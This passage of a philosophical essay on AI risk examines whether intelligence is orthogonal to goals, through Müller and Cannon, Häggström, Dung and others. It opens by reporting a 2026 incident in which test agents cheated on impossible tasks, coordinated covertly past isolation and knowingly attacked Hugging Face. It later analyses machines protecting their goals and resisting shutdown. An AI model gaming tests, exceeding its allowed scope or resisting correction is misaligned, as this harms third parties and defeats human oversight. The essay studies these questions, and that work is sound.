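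In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figures for the message board and the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

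Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them and would fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that agents also hoped to find solutions to specific tasks and to gain access to shared infrastructure. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

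As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. They inferred enough about their situation to look for a scorer outside their own task, but misjudged what it did. A less capable agent would probably have failed the impossible task and stopped, while one with a more accurate world model might have had no reason to attack anyone.

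This is a real case of a narrow objective leading capable agents far outside their task. Passing a test has nothing to do with Hugging Face, and an agent can pursue that goal without wanting power or disliking people. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. But the incident fell far short of threatening humanity, and activity on the message board dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended.

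As Grace's argument would suggest, cooperation let the agents reach milestones that they couldn't have reached alone, according to Wijk and colleagues. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to others, which often delegated parts of it again. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this. Some may have felt they had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Still, it is too simple to say that every agent's final goal was to pass its own test.

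The case doesn't fully fit Drexler's argument about limited tasks. Each agent had a bounded job, but resources outside a job are a distraction only if the agent can finish the job without them. When the job was impossible, going outside its bounds looked like the only way to succeed. Developers who want a system to stay within its task also have to make sure that it will stop when it can't finish.

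The agents met several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of fooling the scorer. The attack also did not need every agent's help. A LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but its refusal did not stop the others. Having many agents did not prevent the attack, although Drexler's proposal also relies on diversity, and these agents had little.

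The findings warrant caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but the transcripts did not capture all the relevant activity. They inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain why the agents acted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they indicate otherwise.

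The incident is also some evidence of how general AI systems were by mid-2026. The agents could read a research paper, write software, divide up a project and keep it going for days. That range of abilities is much wider than AlphaZero's, and it includes several that make a simple goal dangerous. But nearly all the work took place on computers, in a test designed around hacking, so it is weak evidence about their skill elsewhere. The investigators' experience also suggests that the systems' abilities were uneven. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

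## Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

People call AlphaZero intelligent, and they would also call a machine intelligent if it could escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for AI risk wrongly treats these as the same quality. They accept the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. But they argue that both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

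Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. For example, banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the Thames has two places to get a loan. The argument is invalid even though both premises are true.

According to Müller and Cannon, the singularity premise is about general intelligence in a mind like ours but more capable. They take the orthogonality premise to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal without reflecting on the goal itself.

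An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that orthogonality would then hold for only part of general intelligence. Driving skill, for example, is compatible with any destination. But if all the best drivers also choose their own destinations, it doesn't follow that they would drive to any destination.

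A small table in their paper sets out the tension. With the reasons added, it looks like this:

| | Could it go with any goal? | Could it be an existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Yes | Doubtful, because it stays within the problem it has |
| General intelligence | Doubtful, because it can reflect on its goals | Yes |

The argument works only if one row has a "yes" in both columns. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the paper as one of the few rigorous academic criticisms of the case for existential risk, so the charge deserves a close look.

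### General intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the singularity premise still holds, but the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to defend. Müller and Cannon consider four things a defender of the thesis could say about intelligent agents: that they can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would never revise a goal after reflecting, or that they would revise it but not act on the new one. They reply that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. They ask what would stop a far more capable mind from doing the same.

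They also look for an extra assumption that would rescue the thesis, such as relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism were true, reflection couldn't reveal a better goal. They object that people who warn about AI risk neither state nor defend this assumption. They add that it would commit these people to saying that extinction is bad only by their own standards, and that they can't even discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. In his reply to the paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but says he still argues about ethics almost every day.

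The other candidate is that a machine might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible, but they ask whether moral insight can exist without moral motivation, and whether a machine with no motivation at all would be a threat. A machine that lacked only moral motivation could still be a threat, because it could be strongly motivated by another goal, as a paperclip maximiser is by making paperclips.

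### Frames

The argument could instead use instrumental intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then holds, but it is hard to explain how a machine that is intelligent in this sense could threaten anyone. AlphaGo, for instance, is superhuman at Go and harmless.

Müller and Cannon call the limits of such a problem its "frame". They take the term from the frame problem, the puzzle about relevance that Heylighen also uses against the orthogonality thesis. People move between frames easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy it, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

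Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive" however the battle goes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes. She decides which goals matter now, and she may withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both as simply "problem solving" misses the difference between working within one frame and moving between many.

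Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only when it leaves its frame and starts to consider its power supply. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives a similar example of a machine that would realise it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon focus on the word "realise". They argue that a machine that can't widen its frame is no more of a threat than AlphaGo, while one that can seems to have general intelligence. They ask why such a machine wouldn't also realise that its goal might not be worth pursuing.

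### What could AlphaGo+++ think?

To make the question concrete, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of AlphaGo that maximises expected utility. On their reading of the standard argument, it could have the following thoughts:

- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
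- It should kill all humans, because that would also improve its chances.

But it could not have these:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights.
- Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility.
- Other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.
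- Stabbing someone hurts them, so other things being equal it should not do it.
- Some things are more important than its winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- The greatest overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two lists, of what the machine can and cannot understand, is arbitrary. The machine understands people well enough to bribe them and knows what would happen to it if they cut its power, so it would be very strange if it could not understand that stabbing someone hurts them.

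They are right about that, but several thoughts on the second list combine a fact with a verdict about what to do. "Stabbing someone hurts them" is a fact about human bodies, and a machine that expected to deal with people would need to know it. "So it should not do it" is a verdict. A machine planning to dominate the world would also have good reason to predict that its victims would suffer, since suffering people may fight back. Defenders of the argument can accept that the machine would know all of these facts.

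Some of the verdicts could even be useful to the machine. If its goals were inconsistent, it might waste effort undoing its own work, and if it had a reputation for breaking promises, it would find it harder to make deals. It could therefore favour consistency and keep most of its promises while caring only about Go.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental in both premises until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

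The list of thoughts is meant to provide counterexamples, and he answers that "accessible" can mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true.

Everything on the list is weakly accessible. By definition, a superintelligent machine has every cognitive ability that people have, and people can wonder whether it is wrong to break a promise. If the standard argument implied that AlphaGo+++ could not consider that question, the argument would be mistaken.

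Strong accessibility is different because greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible. In Häggström's example, a brilliant astronomer is less likely than a toddler to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods as well as finding truths. If AlphaGo+++ doesn't conclude that killing everyone is wrong, this might be because it is intelligent and the claim, as it understands the words, is false.

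Häggström applies this to two items on the list:

| Thought | Can the machine consider it? | Can it conclude that it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility | Yes | No, if "utility" means games of Go won |
| Other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it | Yes | No, if "better" means better for winning games of Go |

The claim depends heavily on the phrase "other things being equal." Suppose the machine will win 500 games whether or not humanity survives. Killing everyone then changes its utility, by its own measure, by 500 − 500 = 0. Zero isn't negative, so the claim is false on this reading. The same is true of a promise that has no effect on the number of wins.

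This doesn't quite follow, because the machine's goal doesn't determine what English words mean. A vegetarian knows what a restaurant critic means by "a good steak" without wanting one. AlphaGo+++ would presumably also know what people mean when they call a promise-keeper better than a promise-breaker, and it could well agree that the promise-keeper is better by that standard.

Häggström deals with this possibility by replacing "negative utility" with something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as whether killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. He thinks the machine could conclude that it would do either, but he expects it to reply, in effect, that it cares about Go. He thinks his defence would fail only if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover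 and would then be compelled to follow.

A machine may be able to consider a thought and conclude that it is true, and still not act on it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a reply in *Analysis*, relies on this gap between concluding and acting. A superintelligence might give better answers than anyone to the question of what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis allows this because it is about final goals, provided that the machine can lack any motive to do what the papers recommend. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might likewise have no motive to change it.

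If he is right, defenders can still defend the version of the argument that Müller and Cannon reject, which uses general intelligence in both premises. They can grant that the machine is fully able to reflect and deny only that reflection must affect its motivation.

### The exchange on LessWrong

When the paper came out, Cannon posted a summary on LessWrong and asked readers to point out anything he and Müller had missed. Müller, commenting as VCM, explained that the last item on the list used "utility" in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. He wrote that readers didn't have to agree with this claim, only to accept that it was worth considering. On the paper's interpretation, he wrote, the orthogonality thesis implies that "one cannot consider this".

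A reader replied that the thesis has no such implication, because agents can consider anything without being moved by it. The reader's argument is stronger. Bostrom's definition mentions intelligence and final goals but doesn't limit what an agent can think about. The machine could therefore have the thoughts in the second half of the AlphaGo+++ list, and they might or might not affect what it does.

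Another reader tried to think as the machine would. The reader imagined being in a simulation whose other inhabitants felt nothing, and knowing for certain that everyone on Earth was locked in a secret prison. The prisoners' fate depended on a game of Go in the simulation. They would go free if White won and be tortured forever if Black won. The reader would happily bribe Black to lose, do anything to stay switched on, and gather as much power as possible. The reader would care about a reputation for winning honourably only where it helped.

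This makes the pattern of thoughts look much less arbitrary, because an intelligent person could have it. But the person in the story wants to rescue everyone, and Go is only the means. Like the example of the aliens who pay for paperclips, the story is better evidence about how a mind might plan than about what it could want for its own sake. The reader said the elaborate set-up was necessary only because its audience was human and cared about more than Go.

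One reader thought AIXItl, the bounded variant of Hutter's AIXI, was a plain counterexample, since it is clearly superintelligent and its goal never changes. Another reader answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't an example of an agent that reasons about its goals and keeps them. Müller added that the paper had already made this point, and it does say that AIXI and similar systems have no room for revising their reward functions.

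AIXI is evidence that a machine can, at least in theory, work across many frames without reflecting, but it doesn't show what happens when a machine does reflect.

Müller made some concessions of his own. One reader said that hardly anyone believes that superintelligent AI would definitely escape human control, only that it could. Müller confirmed that the paper had meant "definitely", and allowed that the argument might not need anything so strong. He also offered a more careful version of the standard argument:

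1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. So AI poses an existential risk.

This version is valid, so the dispute is now about whether the second premise is true, and in particular whether one system could have both features. Putting the problem this way is fairer than calling the argument invalid, because a defender who explains what "intelligence" means is no longer equivocating but may still be wrong.

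### Dangerous or existentially dangerous?

One reader thought the paper had left out two steps of the case for AI risk: that a goal that looks harmless can be dangerous, and that machines without stable goals would tend to end up with the instrumental goals Omohundro describes, which are also dangerous. Müller replied that nearly every technology can be dangerous, but the paper was about existential risk, and he doubted that instrumental intelligence was enough to take a system from playing a game to dominating the world. In another comment, as VCM, he called such intelligence "very limited". He thought a system would have to be fairly general to pose an existential risk, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

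The distinction also explains the paper's ending. Müller and Cannon conclude that the real problem is highly capable instrumental AI, which could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. They say this risk is perhaps catastrophic. Because it wouldn't come from superintelligence or a singularity, they expect the problem of controlling AI to take a very different form. They add that they may well be wrong, that there may be a sound argument they haven't considered, and that the stakes justify investigating it.

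It is consistent to accept that a system could cause a catastrophe but doubt that it could cause extinction, if the damage happens inside a frame. A system that controls a country's power grid could cause a disaster by balancing the load badly, without ever considering how to get around its operators. Müller doubts that a purely instrumental system could extend its planning from the grid to the operators, the courts and the army, and form a new plan each time someone tried to stop it.

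In his view, people who imagine instrumental intelligence doing all this are really picturing themselves inside the machine, with its utility function in place of their own desires. He asked them for a more detailed account of such a system, based on the machines people are building and not only on the standard theory of rational choice.

### Does finding new means require judging ends?

Everything depends on what it takes to widen a frame. Suppose AlphaGo+++ is about to play a strong opponent, and has learned enough about the world to estimate its chances of winning:

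| Plan | What its world model must include | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Play its best moves | The board | 60% |
| Study the opponent's old games first | The board and the opponent's habits | 75% |
| Bribe the opponent | The opponent, money and what people will do for it | 95% |

Widening the frame adds rows to the table. For each new row, the machine needs a better world model and some way of noticing that the row is worth adding. But it still scores every row by the same last column. Judging ends would mean replacing that column with another, such as how worthwhile each plan is, and adding rows doesn't require that.

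The army example fits the table well. The general withdraws from one battle because that is the best way to win the war, so she gives up an instrumental goal for a more final one, much as AlphaZero does when it sacrifices its queen. She might be brilliant at this and never ask whether her country should be at war. To ask that, she would need something other than her skill at choosing battles, and many generals have apparently succeeded without it.

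Winning was never the final goal of the adult who lets a child win at chess, although the case looks harder because the adult does stop trying to win. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that another parent with an equally wide view might decide that the child had to learn that the world is a hard place, and play to crush them. Taking the wider view reminds each parent of something they already cared about, but it doesn't lead them both to the same better goal.

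Another reader said some people think like lawyers, moving through any number of frames but always looking for the best case for what they already believe. This way of thinking is familiar in humans, which suggests that skill with frames is separate from willingness to question oneself. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence could think this way.

This gives defenders an answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can tell what is relevant wouldn't see the relevance of reflecting on its goals. Defenders can reply that relevance depends on the goal. If the machine's goal is to win, bribery is relevant, but whether winning matters usually isn't, so the machine has no reason to spend time on that question. If the critics mean that the question is relevant whatever the machine wants, they need reasons that apply to every thinker regardless of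 its goals. The view that such reasons exist is respectable in moral philosophy, but it isn't part of the idea of a frame.

The critics have a better point about the last column. "Winning" has an exact definition on a Go board. But if the machine can bribe its opponent, rewrite the rules or play against a copy of itself set to lose, it has to decide whether the resulting games count as wins. As with paperclips, a goal that was clear in a narrow frame becomes vague in a wider one. The machine then has to interpret its goal, which is a kind of thinking about ends. This is still far from ethics, because AlphaGo+++ could decide that all such games count, which would make it more dangerous than before.

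The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence from real systems. The agents that joined in went beyond their own test to another company's computers, even though they recognised that this was out of scope. Recognising this isn't moral insight, but it might have stopped them, and it didn't. The one agent that called the attack malicious stayed out of it. So finding new means sometimes came with a judgement about whether to use them, but often didn't, at least in systems trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

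### What each side still has to show

According to Dung, a critic must show that having particular final goals is a precondition for having, or for learning, certain problem-solving abilities. Showing that highly intelligent machines could reason about morality isn't enough. He thinks current methods suggest that there is no such precondition. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to become excellent at increasing more or less any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems, for instance, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points.

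He leaves open whether the same holds for the wide range of complex real-world tasks that a superintelligence could handle. Perhaps only some rewards can produce such broad ability. If so, the need for that ability would limit the choice of rewards and so, indirectly, the system's goals. He is also unsure how far the point extends beyond reinforcement learning.

Heylighen makes the kind of claim that Dung asks for. He argues that evolved intelligence is tied to values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but it shows only that learning needs some values to guide it, and a bacterium, a wolf and a human have very different ones. To reach the critics' conclusion, he would have to show that broad learning needs values that are good for people.

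One can also make the critics' claim true by definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, and describes hypothetical machines that dissent from the goals people assign them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) similarly distinguishes means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Someone who requires both for full intelligence may fairly say that a paperclip maximiser isn't fully intelligent, but this definition wouldn't make the maximiser any less capable of hacking.

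For that reason it helps to drop the word. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Rewritten in this way, the argument goes as follows:

- Premise 1: People may well build machines that are far more efficient than they are across a very wide range of environments, and they may be unable to control them.
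- Premise 2: Efficiency of that kind can go with more or less any final goal.
- Conclusion: People may be unable to control a machine whose final goal is incompatible with their survival.

"Efficiency" means the same thing in both premises. Its meaning is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, which Müller and Cannon cite as an example of the instrumental sense and which already includes the words "in a wide range of environments". "Instrumental" describes what an ability is for and "general" describes how widely it applies, though Müller and Cannon treat them as competing senses. A chess program and AIXI are both instrumental, but the chess program is narrow and AIXI is as broad as possible.

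This kind of breadth also seems to cover Bostrom's "virtually all domains", including ethics. One LessWrong reader observed that a paperclip maximiser would write a philosophy essay if that led to more paperclips, and could predict what an ethical person would do in a given situation. It would not, however, adopt the essay's conclusions. Defenders may not need that much breadth, since Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important domains.

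The argument therefore needs only one notion of intelligence, which is instrumental intelligence over a wide range of environments. The charge of equivocation fails against anyone who says clearly that they mean this, but it is fair against people who rely on the image of a superhuman person in the first premise and an obedient calculator in the second. The conclusion is also weak, since it is only that a bad outcome is possible, and defenders still have to show that the outcome is likely enough to matter. They also haven't fully met Müller's request for an account of how a real machine, unlike AIXI, could become intelligent across such a wide range of environments while its goal stayed fixed.

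Critics would still have more to prove even if that request could not be met. Müller wrote on LessWrong that the paper assumes that the results of reflecting on goals "are not random". A reader replied that this was no comfort, since machines might reliably conclude that humans were evil beings who had enslaved them. In *Existentialist Risk*, an episode of Reid Blackman's podcast, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen agree with Müller and Cannon that general intelligence brings the capacity to reject the values one was given. Tubert and Tiehen conclude that aligning such a machine with human values is impossible.

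## Would a general intelligence revise a simple goal?

A machine that can reject its goal may still never do so. Häggström considers each of the four possibilities Müller and Cannon raised about reflection, then defends a qualified version of the claim that a machine would never revise its goal.

He rejects the idea that a superintelligence couldn't reflect, since it can do any thinking that people can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goal and then ignore the new one. People do something like this when they resolve to quit smoking and then light a cigarette. But in AI research, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so if it keeps making paperclips exactly as before, it hasn't revised its goal.

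Häggström is less sure whether the machine would reflect on its final goal, though it would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, such as whether to buy steel or mine it. People sometimes find it useful to step back and examine their lives, and they seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more. He admits that this is a wild extrapolation, and that the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

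The remaining possibility is that the machine would examine its goal and keep it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. At that point, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and the goal it already has would nearly always lead to more of them. Petersen sees a general puzzle here. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, but then it is hard to see how the values were final.

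### Why a machine would protect its goal

Goal-content integrity is the instrumental goal of keeping one's present final goals unchanged. Bostrom thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation, at least for software. A paperclip maximiser could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal took over its factories. It would lose far more by surviving with a different goal, because no system would then be working to make paperclips.

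For the same reason, Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a killer. Telling him that he would be content with the murders afterwards would not change his mind, because he is deciding with the values he has now.

This reasoning depends on how the agent evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips. It will make 100 paperclips if it keeps this goal, or 10 paperclips and 500 cakes if it switches to a goal of baking cakes.

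| How the machine evaluates the future | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, knowing that a switch would change its behaviour | 100 | 10 | Keeps it |
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 500 | Switches |
| By its present goal, but without predicting that a switch would change its behaviour | 100 | 100 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues call the agent in the second row "hedonistic" and the one in the third row "ignorant". In their proof, the hedonistic agent adopts a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. Only the agent in the first row has goal-content integrity, and it is the one people usually mean by a "paperclip maximiser".

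The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that the answer is slightly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critics deny.

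People do change their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström goes further and attributes people's flexibility about goals to confusion rather than intelligence. His closest human comparison to a paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

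Dung suggests that the nearest human equivalents of a machine's final goal may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is only partly convincing. Gandhi fasted for political causes, so something he valued could outweigh his need for food. But he presumably still got hungry, which would mean he overrode the drive without losing it.

Having several goals probably explains more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals but not with the whole set. Likewise, keeping a goal may help achieve that goal but not the whole set. A student who wants to be a concert pianist may give up the ambition because practising eight hours a day is ruining her friendships and her health, which she also cares about. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no other goal to weigh against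 it, so the case for goal-content integrity is strongest for single goals like this one, which look the most foolish.

### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that giving the goal up is a mistake about means.

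Southan and his co-authors give the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest in it overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She spends the first day painting, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. She stops painting on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. They conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

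The obvious reply is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They agree that depriving oneself of a necessary means is normally irrational, as it would be if Marian poured away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the failure happens "it is not the agent's goal".

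A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper was not persuaded by this exception. The critic argued that people are irrational about means because they fail to take a necessary step towards something they want, not because they later fail to get it. On this view, Marian's case looks the same as pouring away the paint, since she skips a necessary step while she still wants a blue wall.

Another commenter described the disagreement in terms of what the agent is trying to maximise. Let V₀ be the agent's present way of scoring the world, Vₜ the way it will score the world at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could maximise either of these:

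- E[Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)], which scores the whole future by today's values
- E[Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ)], which scores each moment by the values the agent has at that moment

An agent of the first kind protects its goal, while one of the second kind, like the hedonistic agent in the table, would like to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Southan said he assumed neither kind of agent. He claimed only that giving up a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, because it doesn't leave the agent with an unfulfilled goal.

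He also thought Gandhi's case proved less than it seemed to. Someone who believes murder is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a murderer, but the argument about machines is supposed to work without assumptions about morality. People may also suffer if they abandon a goal that gives their life meaning, while a machine might have no well-being to lose.

The delay objection seems right about the paperclip maximiser as people usually define it. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips over the whole future, abandoning that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. The machine can work this out before it acts, without a separate rule against changing its mind. The timing problem is more serious for the general claim that any superintelligence would preserve its goal, whatever that goal was. For example, a machine might want to paint the wall only for as long as it wants to paint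 the wall. Southan accepts that people may well build machines that protect their goals, but says this would have to come from facts about those machines and not from instrumental rationality alone.

Gallow's work on instrumental convergence supports a similarly moderate conclusion. *The Veto Variable* reports his finding that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving those desires, but would not necessarily do so.

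### When changing the goal serves the goal

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

- Social signalling: if others can read an agent's goals, it may gain by having goals that they trust.
- Social preferences: others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may have a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: it may already want to become, say, an agent that compassion motivates.
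- Storage costs: part of its utility function may cost more to keep than it is worth.

Signalling could make a simple goal more complex. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser of equal strength might each be able to inspect the other's code. A war would destroy most of their factories. If they both rewrote themselves to value paperclips and staples equally, each could trust the other to keep the peace, and the paperclip maximiser might get more paperclips than it could have expected from fighting. It would adopt the more complex goal because doing so served its original one. The bargain would not benefit anyone who could neither offer code for inspection nor threaten the factories.

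People often have preferences about their own goals. For example, they may want to be kinder or less envious. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such preferences unless someone builds them in, so this exception doesn't otherwise apply to it.

Storing a goal uses resources, which favours simpler goals. Suppose a machine's utility function includes a long clause about how to treat works of art on Mars. Storing and checking the clause uses resources that could have produced value worth 5 paperclips. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and getting that decision right would be worth 1,000 paperclips. The expected benefit is only 0.001 paperclips, so the machine should delete the clause. If the clause protected something that the machine valued at ten billion paperclips, the expected benefit would be 10,000 paperclips and the machine should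 keep it. A goal with many parts can therefore lose the minor ones over time, while "make paperclips" has almost no parts to delete and affects every decision.

Häggström describes a case in which a machine gives up even that goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it agrees to rewrite itself.

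The result depends on the captive's decision theory, its general rule for choosing between actions. Häggström says the captive would give in under the two classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory. Part of the motivation for this newer, more controversial theory is to protect agents against blackmail, since there is less point in threatening a machine that is known never to give in.

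Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, present other cases of this kind as counterexamples to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, which they define differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in any given environment. The weak thesis is that each combination is possible in some environment. The kidnapping counts against the strong thesis, because a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't last in that environment. It doesn't count against the weak thesis, since the same machine might keep its goal indefinitely if nobody kidnapped it.

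In all these cases except the one about preferences, the machine adopts whatever goal suits the bargain or its storage limits. Whether the new goal is better for people depends on who else is bargaining, and a superintelligence with no rivals may not need to bargain with anyone.

### What would it take for morality to change the machine's goal?

Critics who hope that a superintelligence would see the error of its ways usually have something other than bargaining in mind. They expect it to discover that making paperclips isn't worth the destruction, and to stop for that reason. Häggström identifies three claims that would make this work:

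- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those truths are.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He had already discussed moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). There he examined it as one of four challenges to Bostrom and Omohundro's theory, and found the criticisms of the theory "far from conclusive".

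All three claims are disputed, though none is eccentric. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% its opposite, externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the true share is lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that they provide some motivation that other motives can override. A paperclip maximiser might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than any moral motive.

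The claim about learning moral truths also assumes that any intelligent mind would find them, which doesn't follow from people knowing some of them. People test their moral beliefs largely against other moral beliefs. If that is the only way to test them, a mind that started with very strange convictions could reason flawlessly and end up with a more consistent set of strange convictions.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. He considers a machine that lacks the faculty to understand these facts, and one whose desire for paperclips overrides the motivation they provide. He also considers a machine that never acquires the motivating beliefs, since it could be highly intelligent without them. A machine's design might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

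These replies depend on the claim that what is true of a fully rational or fully informed agent need not be true of every highly intelligent one. They would not work against the strictest form of the Tall Order, according to which any sufficiently intelligent agent, even one that is intelligent only in Bostrom's sense, would find the moral truths and be unable to resist them. Someone who believes this is denying the thesis itself, and needs to explain how skill at planning could have that effect.

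### The best case for insight into ends

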